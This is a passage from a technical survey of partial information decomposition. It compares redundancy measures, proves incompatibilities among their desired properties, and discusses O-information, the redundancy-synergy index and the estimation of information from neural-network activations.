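One can also define redundancy by looking for a third variable, $Q$, that an observer of either source could obtain, and measuring how much $Q$ reveals about the target. These definitions differ in what counts as obtaining $Q$.

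The strictest version comes from Griffith and colleagues, who built on Gács and Körner's notion of common information. It requires $Q$ to be a deterministic function of $X_1$ and of $X_2$ separately. In the RdnXor circuit, both sources contain the same letter, so $Q$ can be that letter and the redundancy is 1 bit. They describe their measure as a lower bound on any reasonable measure of redundancy.

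This lower bound is usually zero. If every combination of source values can occur, however rarely, no function of one source always agrees with a non-constant function of the other. The cat and dog neurons disagree on 18% of pictures, so their redundancy is zero under this measure, and the usual equations give a synergy of 0.742 − 0.531 − 0.531 = −0.320 bits. Activations in a real network are almost always noisy in this sense, so the measure would miss most of the overlap of interest. A later version by the same group only requires that $Q$ add nothing to what each source already provides about the target. This gives a higher redundancy, but atoms can still be negative.

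Kolchinsky loosened the requirement further with an ordering due to the statistician David Blackwell. One source is below another in this order if an observer of the second could imitate it by adding noise. More exactly, some random procedure turns the second source's value into one with the same relationship to the target as the first. Blackwell's theorem says that this holds exactly when the second source is at least as good for every decision problem. Kolchinsky's redundancy is the most information about the target that any $Q$ below all the sources can carry:

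$$I_\cap^{\prec} = \max_Q I(Q;Y) \quad \text{with } Q \preceq_Y X_i \text{ for every } i.$$

For the cat and dog neurons, $X_1$ qualifies as $Q$ because $X_2$ has the same relationship to the label. The redundancy is then 0.531 bits, and the same argument gives 0.311 bits for the AND gate. For the two-bit copy, $Q$ must depend on the target only through the first bit and also only through the second, so it is constant and the redundancy is zero.

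The motivation for this measure is much the same as for BROJA, and the two agree whenever one source is below the other in Blackwell's order, but this measure also works for any number of sources. With the usual equations, however, some atoms can be negative. Kolchinsky therefore abandons the equation that derives synergy from redundancy and defines the union of the sources' information separately, as the least information carried by any variable that is above every source in Blackwell's order. The resulting quantities are easy to interpret, but they no longer come from a single set of atoms that adds up to the joint information.

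A measure based on the Blackwell order need not satisfy the identity property. Mages and colleagues apply the order separately to each target outcome, treated as a yes-or-no variable for whether it occurred. Their atoms are non-negative for any number of sources. But in the two-bit copy, the sources are equally informative about each of these variables, so the measure reduces to $I_{\min}$ and again gives 1 bit.

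### The values side by side

The next table gives the redundancy, in bits, of the two-bit copy, the AND gate and the cat and dog neurons under eight measures. Harder and colleagues report the copy and AND values for $I_{\min}$ and $I_{\text{red}}$, and Bertschinger and colleagues do so for BROJA. The other values follow from the definitions.

| Measure | Two-bit copy | AND gate | Cat and dog neurons |
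|---|---|---|---|
| $I_{\min}$ (Williams and Beer) | 1 | 0.311 | 0.531 |
| $I_{\text{red}}$ (Harder and colleagues) | 0 | 0.311 | 0.531 |
| BROJA (Bertschinger and colleagues) | 0 | 0.311 | 0.531 |
| Blackwell order (Kolchinsky) | 0 | 0.311 | 0.531 |
| Deterministic common variable (Griffith and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common change in surprisal (Ince) | 0 | 0.104 | 0.578 |
| Informative and misinformative minimum (Finn and Lizier) | 1 | 0.561 | 0.816 |
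| Shared exclusions (Makkeh and colleagues) | 0.415 | 0.123 | 0.588 |

The first four measures differ only on the copy. They agree on the AND gate and the neurons because they always agree when the target is binary and the two sources have identical statistics. The choice among them therefore matters little for two similar units and a binary label, and much more when the target has several parts. The three pointwise measures differ from them even on the neurons. They give more redundancy than the 0.531 bits that each neuron carries about the target, which makes the unique information negative.

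Liardi and colleagues checked each measure against a list of about twenty properties. BROJA satisfies the most, at 16, and common change in surprisal the fewest, at 5. Supporters of pointwise measures deliberately reject some of these properties, so the counts do not rank the measures. Liardi and colleagues advise choosing a measure based on the research question. If the atoms are meant to be quantities that someone could transmit or use, they should not be negative. If the sources are the past states of two units and the target is their joint future state, a measure that gives zero redundancy for independent sources is a natural choice.

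### Source and mechanistic redundancy

Harder and colleagues distinguish source redundancy, which appears as mutual information between the sources, from mechanistic redundancy, which comes from the way the target depends on the sources. Redundancy between independent sources, as in the AND gate, is mechanistic.

Two dice numbered 0 to 5 illustrate mechanistic and source redundancy. The target is one die plus $\alpha$ times the other. If the dice are independent, any redundancy is mechanistic. When $\alpha$ is 1, the target is the ordinary sum, and independent dice have some redundancy because a high roll on either is evidence of a high total. When $\alpha$ is 6, every pair of rolls gives a different total, so the target is equivalent to a copy of both dice and the redundancy is zero. If the dice always show the same number, the redundancy is about 2.58 bits for any $\alpha$, and all of it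 is source redundancy.

Partly correlated dice have both source and mechanistic redundancy. Harder and colleagues don't define either rigorously, because it isn't always clear how to separate them. They say only that if the sources are independent, any redundancy is mechanistic. For partly correlated dice and intermediate values of $\alpha$, BROJA gives less redundancy than $I_{\text{red}}$ and varies less with $\alpha$. Bertschinger and colleagues say they have no argument for which behaviour is more intuitive.

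When mechanistic redundancy is combined with the identity property, adding detail to the target can reduce redundancy. Rauh and colleagues note that, under BROJA, the two inputs of an AND gate share 0.311 bits about the output but nothing about the inputs and output taken together. The added detail turns shared information into unique information because the inputs are equally useful for predicting the output, but each is better than the other for predicting itself. Similarly, two units in a network can be redundant about whether a model refuses a request but not about a target that also records the reason for the refusal. Liardi and colleagues point out that some researchers find this behaviour surprising, and they also list it among the objections to $I_{\min}$.

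### Five definitions applied to pyramidal cells

Kay, Schulz and Phillips (2022), in *A Comparison of Partial Information Decompositions Using Data from Real and Simulated Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells*, tested how much the choice of definition matters for biological data. These cells are large cortical neurons that receive one set of inputs near the cell body (basal) and another at the far end of a long dendrite (apical). The researchers used five definitions, including BROJA and pointwise measures, to decompose the information that the two sets of inputs carry about the cell's firing.

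Two of the five definitions gave much more synergy and redundancy than the others, along with large amounts of negative unique information. The definitions agreed better on how the atoms changed within a neuron when the experimenters inhibited its dendrite, except on redundancy, where two definitions led to a different statistical conclusion from the other three. Three of the five supported an earlier finding that inhibiting the dendrite weakens the amplifying effect of the apical input.

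In data from a simulated cell, three of five definitions suggested that control of firing passes from the apical to the basal input as the basal input gets stronger. The other two showed a shifting mixture of information and misinformation. All five gave varying degrees of support to the broader idea that the apical input acts as context for the basal one.

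## Properties that no definition can satisfy together

Researchers still disagree about how to measure redundancy, partly because no measure can have all the properties they want. The proofs are short and use systems of two or three bits.

### The properties at stake

Mutual information is never negative, it obeys a chain rule, and it doesn't depend on how anyone labels the outcomes. Each of these has a counterpart for PID:

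- **Local positivity.** No atom is negative.
- **Target chain rule.** If the target has two parts, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, the redundancy about both is the redundancy about $Y_1$ plus the redundancy about $Y_2$ for an observer who already knows $Y_1$:

$$I_\cap(\alpha;Y_1Y_2) = I_\cap(\alpha;Y_1) + I_\cap(\alpha;Y_2|Y_1).$$

- **Relabelling invariance.** Giving the values of a source or target new names, one for one, changes no atom.

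The last term of the chain rule is the average of the redundancies computed separately for each value of $Y_1$. Relabelling invariance holds for any measure that uses only the probabilities of outcomes, as all 19 measures in the catalogue by Liardi and colleagues do. Early papers therefore relied on it without listing it as an assumption.

### Three bits in a two-bit target

Let the sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits, let a third source $X_3$ be their XOR, and let the target $Y$ consist of all three. This system is called XOR-source-copy. The target has four equally likely values (000, 011, 101 and 110), so its entropy is 2 bits. Each source carries 1 bit about it. Any two sources are independent, but together they determine the third, so each pair carries all 2 bits.

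Rauh and colleagues used this system in 2014 to prove that no measure can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms, local positivity and the identity property together. The proof has three steps:

1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ determine $Y$, and $Y$ determines them, so $Y$ is just the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ under other names. The identity property then sets the redundancy between $X_1$ and $X_2$ equal to their mutual information, which is zero because they are independent. The same holds for the other two pairs and, by monotonicity, for all three sources together. The atoms at {1}{2}{3}, {1}{2}, {1}{3} and {2}{3} are therefore all zero.
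2. $X_2$ and $X_3$ together determine $X_1$. The identity property, applied to $X_1$ and this pair, makes their redundancy 1 bit. All the atoms below {1}{23} are zero, so the atom there is 1 bit. So are the atoms at {2}{13} and {3}{12}.
3. These three atoms lie below {12}{13}{23}, where the redundancy cannot exceed the target's 2 bits. They already add up to 3, so the atom at {12}{13}{23} must be −1 bit or lower.

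Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, needed only a weaker assumption, Ince's independent identity property, which constrains only independent sources. The three sources carry 1 bit each, for a sum of 3, but only 2 bits together. Information that exactly one source provides alone counts equally in the sum and the joint total, and information that no single source provides counts only in the joint total. If no atom is negative, the extra bit in the sum must come from information that at least two sources each provide alone, so some pair must have positive redundancy. But relabelling invariance and the independent identity property make the redundancy of every pair zero.

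Liardi and colleagues list the result in this form. It holds even without the inequality in the monotonicity axiom. The conflict arises with three or more sources, but not with two, where the BROJA measure has all these properties.

The table shows this system's decomposition under three measures from the previous section. The values are in bits and follow from the definitions. Atoms not shown are zero.

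| Measure | {1}{2}{3} | {1}{2}, {1}{3}, {2}{3} | {1}{23}, {2}{13}, {3}{12} | {12}{13}{23} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I_{\min}$ | 1 | 0 each | 0 each | 1 |
| Shared exclusions | 0 | 0.415 each | 0.170 each | 0.245 |
| Common change in surprisal | 0 | 0 each | 1 each | −1 |

Each row sums to 2 bits. $I_{\min}$ avoids a negative atom by treating one bit as common to all three sources, although any two of them are independent. Shared exclusions also violates the independent identity property. It has no negative atoms here, but it does in other systems. Common change in surprisal satisfies the property and has the negative atom that the proof predicts.

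### Two answers from one chain rule

The target chain rule causes trouble with only two sources. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ again be independent fair bits with XOR $Z$, and let the target be $X_1$ together with $Z$. Matthias and colleagues apply the chain rule in both orders:

- **$X_1$, then $Z$.** $X_2$ carries no information about $X_1$, so the sources have no redundancy about it. To an observer who knows $X_1$, that source is a constant and cannot share any information about $Z$. The total is 0 bits.
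- **$Z$, then $X_1$.** Neither source alone carries information about $Z$, so the redundancy about it is zero. But to an observer who knows $Z$, each source reveals the other, and both reveal $X_1$. The total is 1 bit.

Local positivity, the chain rule and relabelling invariance cannot all hold, because the order in which a target's parts are listed should not change the result. Liardi and colleagues independently proved that the chain rule conflicts even with Williams and Beer's three axioms, assuming that the order of the parts doesn't matter. Mutual information avoids the problem because it involves only one source. But redundancy depends on how the sources relate to each other, and learning part of the target can turn independent sources into copies.

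Finn and Lizier had already found a conflict in this system, but they also assumed the identity property and attributed the conflict to it. Matthias and colleagues show that local positivity and the chain rule together imply the identity property, so dropping it as an assumption doesn't remove the conflict.

Any two of the three properties are compatible. To combine local positivity with the chain rule, Matthias and colleagues apply $I_{\min}$ to the parts of the target in the order listed. Taking $X_1$ then $Z$ gives each source 1 bit of unique information, while taking $Z$ then $X_1$ gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. The two results have no nonzero atoms in common, although the system and its probabilities are the same.

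### Other conflicts

The next table lists the main incompatibilities from Liardi and colleagues' catalogue. Every row also assumes relabelling invariance and Williams and Beer's symmetry and self-redundancy axioms.

| Properties that conflict | Fewest sources | System that exposes the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Local positivity, independent identity | 3 | XOR-source-copy |
| Target chain rule, monotonicity | 2 | $X_1$ and $X_2$, with $X_1$ and their XOR as the target |
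| Strong symmetry, monotonicity, local positivity | 3 | XOR-source-copy |
| Non-negative redundancy, independent identity, target monotonicity, mechanistic redundancy | 2 | AND gate |

Strong symmetry requires redundancy to stay the same when a source and the target swap roles. Together with Williams and Beer's axioms, it implies the identity property and so leads to the same contradiction. None of the 19 measures satisfies strong symmetry. Target monotonicity requires that adding detail to the target never reduces redundancy. If independent sources have no redundancy about a copy of themselves, target monotonicity implies that they have none about any function of themselves, which rules out the AND gate's 0.311 bits of redundancy.

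Liardi and colleagues also used an automatic theorem prover to check which of 20 properties could hold together, given the known theorems. For two sources, assuming Williams and Beer's axioms, the prover ruled out only the chain rule, leaving 19 properties. For more sources, the largest compatible set has 18 properties and excludes local positivity. If local positivity is kept, 17 properties remain when relabelling invariance is dropped, or 16 when the two identity properties are dropped.

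These counts are upper limits, because the prover uses only the theorems it is given. No existing measure reaches them, and Liardi and colleagues suspect that some conflicts remain undiscovered. The AND gate shows a conflict among the 19. The Blackwell property says that a source has no unique information exactly when it is no better than the others for any decision. The gate's two inputs are equally useful for predicting the output, so neither has unique information and their redundancy is 0.311 bits. But independent identity, target monotonicity and relabelling invariance together imply that the redundancy is zero, as in the last row of the table. So even with two sources, a researcher has to give up more than the chain rule.

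### Four ways out, and what they cost

Pointwise measures allow negative atoms, which are interpreted as misinformation. The shared exclusions measure, for example, gives the two inputs of an XOR a redundancy of −0.585 bits. Suppose both inputs are 0, so the output is 0. An observer who learns only that at least one input is 0 can rule out the case in which both are 1. The output is 0 in only one of the three remaining cases, so the probability of the true output falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Learning the value of either input alone brings the probability back to 1/2, so each input has +0.585 bits of unique information. Matthias and colleagues consider this interpretation principled, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a measure with negative atoms.

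The chain rule conflicts with other requirements even if atoms can be negative. Matthias and colleagues show that any measure with the chain rule and relabelling invariance must violate one of two much weaker requirements: that a source with no information about the target has no redundancy with another source, and that two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it. Both measures in the catalogue that satisfy the chain rule (shared exclusions and Finn and Lizier's) violate the first. If the target is a copy of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is an unrelated coin flip, Finn and Lizier's measure gives 1 bit of redundancy. The usual equations then give the coin −1 bit of unique information and the pair 1 bit of synergy. In a network, a unit that fluctuated at random would look fully redundant under this measure with the unit that carried the label.

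Another option is to reject the identity property and its weaker form, both of which $I_{\min}$ violates. Independent bits can then count as redundant. Matthias and colleagues argue that the property should not be a universal requirement, because it concerns a special case and doesn't extend any basic property of mutual information. They add that it need not hold if redundancy means the knowledge that several observers have in common, which is how they interpret shared exclusions. Rejecting the property probably sacrifices the least when the target is something other than the sources themselves, such as a label, because the property then doesn't directly constrain the result.

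Chicharro would keep the independent identity property and drop relabelling invariance for the target. Rauh and colleagues' proof then fails at its first step, because a target that records three bits need not be equivalent to one that records two of them. Liardi and colleagues think this option deserves more attention, since redundancy that comes from a mechanism may depend on what the target is made of. But Matthias and colleagues consider relabelling invariance the hardest property to give up. They argue that a forecaster's uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should not depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Without invariance, a network study could get different atoms depending on whether it stored the same label as a class number or as a list of attributes.

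Kolchinsky abandons the inclusion-exclusion principle, which says that the information available from at least one of two sources is the sum of what each carries minus their redundancy. He argues against it using XOR-source-copy, where there is zero redundancy among the sources and the three-source version of the rule gives 3 bits, more than the target contains. Matthias and colleagues object that any information $X_1$ carries is either also in $X_2$ or not, so redundant and unique information must add up to $I(X_1;Y)$, or at least one of them is misnamed.

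### A theorem against the lattice

In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) attribute the incompatibility to the lattice itself. In XOR-source-copy, each of the three bits is determined by the other two together but not by either alone, which gives 1 bit of synergy. These synergies add up to 3 bits, but the system contains only 2, so the same synergy has been counted more than once.

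Lyu and colleagues claim that no rule for adding atoms can always give the total information. They compare XOR-source-copy with a larger system of three separate XORs. Each source in the larger system holds one bit from every XOR, and the target contains three independent bits, one from each source. The source that holds a target bit provides it, and so do the other two sources together, so the atoms at {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} are 1 bit each. They argue that any measure that satisfies their axioms and the independent identity property gives both systems the same atoms. But the total information is 2 bits in XOR-source-copy and 3 bits in the larger system, so no rule can calculate it from the atoms alone.

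As stated, the theorem seems to need the further assumption that no atom is negative. Kolchinsky's redundancy measure with the ordinary subtraction rule satisfies the listed axioms, and under it the atom at {12}{13}{23} is 0 in the larger system and −1 in XOR-source-copy. The atoms add up to the correct total in both cases. Liardi and colleagues found the same unstated assumption in another of the group's proofs. With the assumption added, the theorem still rules out keeping both non-negative atoms and the independent identity property by changing only how the atoms add up.

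For three or more sources, Lyu and colleagues therefore stop using the lattice and define only the information unique to one source and the synergy that needs all the sources. For two sources, their formula needs no optimisation. It replaces $X_1$ with a variable $X_1'$ that has the same relationship to the target $Y$ but is independent of $X_2$ once $Y$ is known, and it defines the unique information as $I(X_1';Y|X_2)$.

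This formula handles copies badly. For the cat and dog neurons, it gives 0.211 bits of unique information. If the second neuron is an exact copy of the first, errors included, the formula still gives 0.211 bits of unique information, and the synergy is −0.211 bits. Liardi and colleagues record the same fault in their entry on Lyu's measure. The fault is serious for network studies, which often aim to find duplicated units.

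### Consequences for network studies

With two sources, BROJA satisfies non-negativity of the atoms, the identity property and relabelling invariance, but no definition can satisfy all three and the chain rule. The chain rule matters when the target has several parts. For example, a study might decompose the information that two attention heads carry about the grammatical role of the next word, and then the information they carry about the word itself given its role. Under BROJA, the two redundancies may not add up to the redundancy about the role and the word together, and reversing the order can change the sum.

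With three or more sources, a two-source decomposition can still be used by treating some sources as a group. Rauh and colleagues suggest measuring the information unique to one variable against all the others together. They prove that BROJA's unique information never increases when the comparison group grows, so adding heads to the group cannot increase the information that appears unique to the head under study. Synergy can disappear when a group grows. If the target is the XOR of two units, they have 1 bit of synergy, but if the first unit is also added to the second unit's group, the synergy drops to zero because that group can compute the target alone.

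A full decomposition of three or more sources requires one of the four ways out, and researchers who report one should state which they chose. The theorems apply to measures meant for every possible system, and Matthias and colleagues point out that a measure could still have all the desired properties on a restricted class of distributions. Their proofs also cover only discrete variables, so they do not settle whether a measure built solely for continuous variables, such as activations, could avoid the conflicts.

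The number of values the target can take also matters. Both main counterexamples need a target with four possible values. Liardi and colleagues report that for a yes-or-no target, the non-negative measure by Mages and colleagues agrees with BROJA. A study of whether a model refuses a request can therefore use that measure to decompose the information from three or more heads without negative atoms, and the results will agree with BROJA's for each pair. This guarantee does not apply if the target also includes which of several reasons the model had for refusing.

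## Summary measures that avoid the full decomposition

Nobody can list the atoms for twelve attention heads, and even with three heads a researcher has to choose which desirable property of the decomposition to give up. With two sources, interaction information avoids both problems, because it gives redundancy minus synergy without a redundancy measure. Several measures are meant to do the same for larger groups by replacing the atoms with one or two totals for the whole group.

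### Total correlation, its dual and O-information

Total correlation compares the entropy that $n$ variables would have if they were independent with the entropy they actually have:

$$\text{TC} = \sum_i H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

Dual total correlation starts from the joint entropy and removes whatever is private to one variable. Writing $X_{-i}$ for all the variables except $X_i$,

$$\text{DTC} = H(X_1,\dots,X_n) - \sum_i H(X_i|X_{-i}).$$

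Dual total correlation is the randomness that at least two variables share. For two variables, it and total correlation both equal the mutual information. Both measures are much older than PID. According to *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* (2020), Watanabe introduced total correlation in 1960 and Han introduced dual total correlation in 1978.

Total correlation and dual total correlation can differ when there are three variables. Three copies of a fair coin flip have a joint entropy of 1 bit, whereas three independent flips would have 3, so the total correlation is 2 bits. Each copy determines the others, so none has private entropy, and the dual total correlation equals the joint entropy of 1 bit. In an XOR triple, two bits are independent fair coin flips and the third is their XOR. The joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is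 1 bit. Any two of the bits determine the third, so again there is no private entropy, and the dual total correlation is 2 bits.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, subtract one from the other and call the result O-information, short for "information about Organisational structure":

$$\Omega = \text{TC} - \text{DTC}.$$

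O-information is +1 bit for the three copies and −1 bit for the XOR triple. A positive value means that redundancy dominates the group, and a negative value means that synergy does. O-information is zero for two variables and equals interaction information for three. For larger groups, it is a sum of three-way interaction informations. With the variables listed in order, each term is the interaction information between one variable, the group of variables before it and the group after it.

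For $n$ binary variables, O-information ranges from $2-n$ to $n-2$. Only parity (each variable is the XOR of all the others) reaches the minimum, and only $n$ copies of one variable reach the maximum. Values near the extremes constrain how much information every pair shares. With five binary variables, a value of +2.5 means each pair shares at least half a bit, and −2.5 means no pair shares more than half a bit. Values between −2 and +2 don't limit how much any particular pair shares.

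Rosas and colleagues also tested O-information on simulated systems of five spins with random interactions. It was usually very close to zero when the spins interacted only in pairs, and it became negative as the researchers allowed interactions among three or more spins.

### What a zero can mean

O-information adds up across independent subsystems. If a system consists of three copies of a fair coin flip and an independent XOR triple, the O-information of all six variables is +1 − 1 = 0. Six independent coins also have an O-information of 0, even though they contain neither the redundancy of the copies nor the synergy of the XOR triple.

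The two systems differ in how strongly their variables depend on each other. The copies and the XOR triple together have 3 bits each of total correlation (TC) and dual total correlation (DTC), while the unrelated coins have none of either. In *Translating Measures onto Mechanisms*, Rebbin, Down and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend reporting O-information, TC − DTC, together with S-information, TC + DTC, so that readers can see the strength of the dependence as well as its balance between redundancy and synergy.

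This doesn't settle every case. Six coins that form three separate pairs, with the two coins in each pair always equal, also have 3 bits of total correlation and 3 bits of dual total correlation, but no group of three or more interacts. Computing O-information for smaller groups distinguishes the two cases, since the copies on their own give +1 and the XOR triple gives −1. But a researcher has to know which groups to test, and twelve heads contain 220 groups of three. In the RdnXor circuit, no choice of group helps, because the same three variables carry both the redundant letter and the synergistic digit, and the O-information of any pair is zero by definition.

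### Interaction information beyond three variables

Interaction information extends to any number of variables by adding the entropies of all groups of odd size and subtracting those of all groups of even size. For $n$ copies of a fair coin, the result is +1 bit. For parity, it is −1 bit when $n$ is odd and +1 bit when $n$ is even. Adding a variable to a purely synergistic system therefore flips the sign, and parity and copies have the same value whenever the number of variables is even, as in the earlier three-source example.

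Williams and Beer showed which atoms interaction information combines. With three sources and a target, it adds {123}, the synergy of all three sources, and {1}{2}{3}, the redundancy among them. It subtracts the three atoms like {1}{23}, the three like {12}{13}, and twice {12}{13}{23}.

The other nine atoms cancel, including all information that exactly two of the sources share. If two of three heads each supply a bit about the label and the third supplies nothing, the four-variable interaction information is zero. For the secret that any two of three sources reveal, it is −3.17 bits, or minus twice the entropy of the secret, because all 1.585 bits are in the atom that the formula subtracts twice.

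Interaction information also takes much more computation as variables are added, because it needs the entropy of every group of variables. For twelve variables, that means 4,095 entropies. O-information needs only 25: the joint entropy of all twelve, the entropy of each variable, and the entropy of each group that leaves out one variable.

### The redundancy-synergy index

O-information treats all variables alike, which is a drawback when a study is about a target. Suppose three attention heads all copy the same bit and this bit has nothing to do with the label. The O-information of the three heads and the label is +1, although the heads carry no information about the label. The redundancy-synergy index, a well-known measure in computational neuroscience, counts only information about the target:

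$$\text{RSI} = \sum_i I(X_i;Y) - I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y).$$

The index is positive when the amounts of information that the sources individually carry about the target sum to more than the information they carry jointly, zero when the two are equal, and negative when the sum is smaller. For $n$ sources that all copy a one-bit target, the index is $n-1$. For a target that is the XOR of $n$ independent fair bits, it is −1 for any $n \geq 2$.

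Rosas, Mediano and Gastpar (2024), in *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence*, prove that the index equals the O-information of the sources and target together, minus the O-information of the sources conditional on the target. For example, if the target is the XOR of three independent fair bits, the four variables have an O-information of −2. Once the target is known, the three sources form an XOR triple with an O-information of −1, so the index is −2 − (−1) = −1. With only two sources, the subtracted term is always zero, so the index equals the O-information of the three variables.

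They also link the index to a choice between two models of the data. In the first, the target determines each source separately, apart from noise. In the second, the sources are independent and jointly determine the target. As the number of samples grows, the per-sample log-likelihood advantage of the best model of the first type over the best of the second approaches the index. The cat and dog neurons err independently once the label is fixed, so they fit the first model, and their index is +0.320 bits. The inputs of the AND gate are independent, so they fit the second model, and their index is −0.189 bits.

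### How many sources can supply a bit, and how many it needs

With more than two sources, it is less clear what the index balances. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht and colleagues give each atom two counts. Its degree of redundancy is the number of sources that can each supply it alone, and its degree of vulnerability is the number of sources whose individual loss would make it unavailable. These degrees are 3 and 0 for the atom {1}{2}{3}, 1 and 1 for {1}, and 0 and 3 for {123}. They are 0 and 1 for {12}{13}, because no single source supplies that atom and only $X_1$ is indispensable to it.

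Averaging these degrees over all the atoms, weighted by their size, appears to require the full decomposition. It doesn't. The information that $X_i$ carries alone is the sum of all the atoms it can supply, so adding up the single-source informations counts each atom once for every source that suffices. Similarly, $I(X_i;Y|X_{-i})$ is the sum of all the atoms that would be lost without $X_i$, so adding these up counts each atom once for every source it needs. Dividing by the joint information gives the average degree of redundancy and the average degree of vulnerability:

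$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y|X_{-i})}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}.$$

Both run from 0 to $n$. Gutknecht and colleagues call them Shannon observables because ordinary entropies determine them, whichever redundancy measure defines the atoms.

The index is $(\bar r - 1)$ times the joint information. It gives an atom that $k$ sources can each supply a weight of $k-1$, and every atom that no single source can supply the same weight of −1. Gutknecht and colleagues define a dual index, $(1-\bar v)$ times the joint information, that gives extra weight to information that depends on many sources. The table lists all four quantities for systems from this and earlier sections, with the two indices in bits.

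| System | $\bar r$ | $\bar v$ | Index | Dual index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the target | 3 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Target is the XOR of three bits | 0 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| One informative source, two unrelated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret that any two of three sources reveal | 0 | 0 | −1.585 | +1.585 |
| Parity with a copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| XOR-source-copy | 1.5 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| AND gate | 0.767 | 1.233 | −0.189 | −0.189 |
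| Cat and dog neurons | 1.431 | 0.569 | +0.320 | +0.320 |

With two sources, $\bar r$ and $\bar v$ always add up to 2, so either one determines the other and the two indices agree. With three, the indices can disagree completely, as they do for the secret. It is synergistic because no single source reveals anything about it, but it is also robust because any one source can be lost without losing any information about it. The index is as negative as it can be, and the dual index is as positive as it can be. Calling the secret redundant or synergistic is therefore ambiguous unless the sense is specified.

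The interpretation of $\bar r$ depends on the choice of PID even though its value does not. For XOR-source-copy, the three redundancy measures in the previous section give quite different atoms, but each set averages to $\bar r = 1.5$ and $\bar v = 0$. A value of $\bar r > 1$ is usually taken to mean that some information must be available from more than one individual source, which assumes that no atom is negative. Under common change in surprisal, no two sources share anything, and $\bar r$ exceeds 1 only because a negative atom reduces the total it is divided by.

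Even without negative atoms, the average $\bar r$ gives only weak bounds in large groups. If $\bar r$ is below 1, at least a fraction $1-\bar r$ of the information is unavailable from any single source. If $\bar r$ is above 1, at least a fraction $(\bar r-1)/(n-1)$ is available from each of two or more sources. For twelve heads, this lower bound is only 9% when $\bar r = 2$, and redundant information is certain to be the majority only when $\bar r$ exceeds 6.5.

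### An error-correcting code

The Hamming (7,4) code is an example in which $\bar r$ and $\bar v$ change separately. A sender adds three parity bits to four random message bits so that the receiver can correct any single error. Each bit flips during transmission with the same small probability. Gutknecht and colleagues treat the seven received bits as the sources and one of the message bits as the target.

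Without noise, $\bar r$ is 1 and $\bar v$ is 0. The receiver can read the message bit directly from the bit's own position or compute it from certain sets of three other bits, so no position is essential. At every noise level, the bit's own position is the only one that carries information about the bit by itself.

A little noise makes that position unreliable, and the receiver gains by combining it with the others to correct errors. Some of the information now comes only from combinations, so $\bar r$ falls below 1. The receiver can no longer reconstruct a missing bit perfectly from the others, so $\bar v$ rises. As the noise increases, the parity relations fail first because each involves several noisy bits. The bit's own position then carries almost all the remaining information, and both averages approach 1. Over part of this range they rise together, which cannot happen with two sources.

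### Choosing a measure

The next table compares the measures on what they require, and gives for each a pair of systems that it cannot tell apart.

| Measure | Needs a target | Depends on the chosen PID | Terms for $n$ variables or sources | Systems with the same value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PID | yes | yes | 18 for 3, 7,579 for 5 | – |
| Total correlation | no | no | $n+1$ | three copies; two separate XOR triples |
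| Dual total correlation | no | no | $n+1$ | an XOR triple; two separate pairs of copies |
| O-information | no | no | $2n+1$ | three copies beside an XOR triple; six unrelated coins |
| Interaction information | no | no | $2^n-1$ | four copies; four-variable parity |
| Index and $\bar r$ | yes | no | $n+1$ | parity with a copy; one informative source |
| Dual index and $\bar v$ | yes | no | $n+1$ | three copies; parity with a copy |

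Reporting $\bar r$ and $\bar v$ together resolves the last two rows but not every case. Gutknecht and colleagues describe a two-bit target in which the first bit is the XOR of two sources and two other sources each copy the second bit. Both averages are 1, as if each bit were unique to one source. Taken separately, the XOR pair has $\bar r = 0$ and $\bar v = 2$, and the copying pair has $\bar r = 2$ and $\bar v = 0$. As with O-information, computing the averages for subsets solves the problem if the researcher already has some idea of how the network divides its work.

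The averages also depend on how many units a layer has. Duplicating every neuron in a layer would double $\bar r$ and reduce $\bar v$ to zero without changing what the layer encodes. Comparisons between layers are therefore safest when the layers are the same width, as in the classifier that Gutknecht and colleagues used to test whether $\bar v$ predicts the damage from silencing a neuron.

These measures can be harder to estimate than their short lists of terms suggest. Each one except the full PID includes at least one term that covers all the variables at once. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) points out that calculating such entropies from data requires either density estimation or an assumption about the distribution, typically that it is Gaussian. Twelve neurons with eight activation levels each have about 69 billion joint states, so even a very large dataset would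 leave almost all of them unobserved.

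## Estimating the parts from continuous activations

The examples so far use variables with a few values and known probabilities. A network's activations are real numbers, and a researcher sees only a finite sample of them. Every method of estimating the atoms from that sample relies on assumptions about the network or the data that can change the result.

### Infinite or trivial information

A trained network usually computes a fixed function of its input. Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 pictures, half cats and half dogs, through an untrained network with a smooth activation function and records one neuron at full precision. Almost certainly no two pictures produce exactly the same activation, so the activation identifies the picture and therefore its label. The neuron carries the full 1 bit of label information even though the network is untrained. The same holds for every other neuron,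 so a decomposition without negative atoms must assign 1 bit of redundancy to any pair.

*Partial Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider et al., 2022) explains that the mutual information between a layer and the label is constant in this way, and infinite when the features are continuous. This result is correct but useless, because no later layer could read the label from the tenth decimal place of an activation.

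An early remedy was to sort recorded activations into bins. With one bin the information is zero, and with very fine bins it returns to the trivial value, so the estimate depends on the bin width. The network still computes with the full-precision values, so a later layer's bins can separate labels that an earlier layer's bins mix together. This violates the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing a variable cannot add information about another variable. Ehrlich and colleagues say that such estimates at best measure how the activations cluster.

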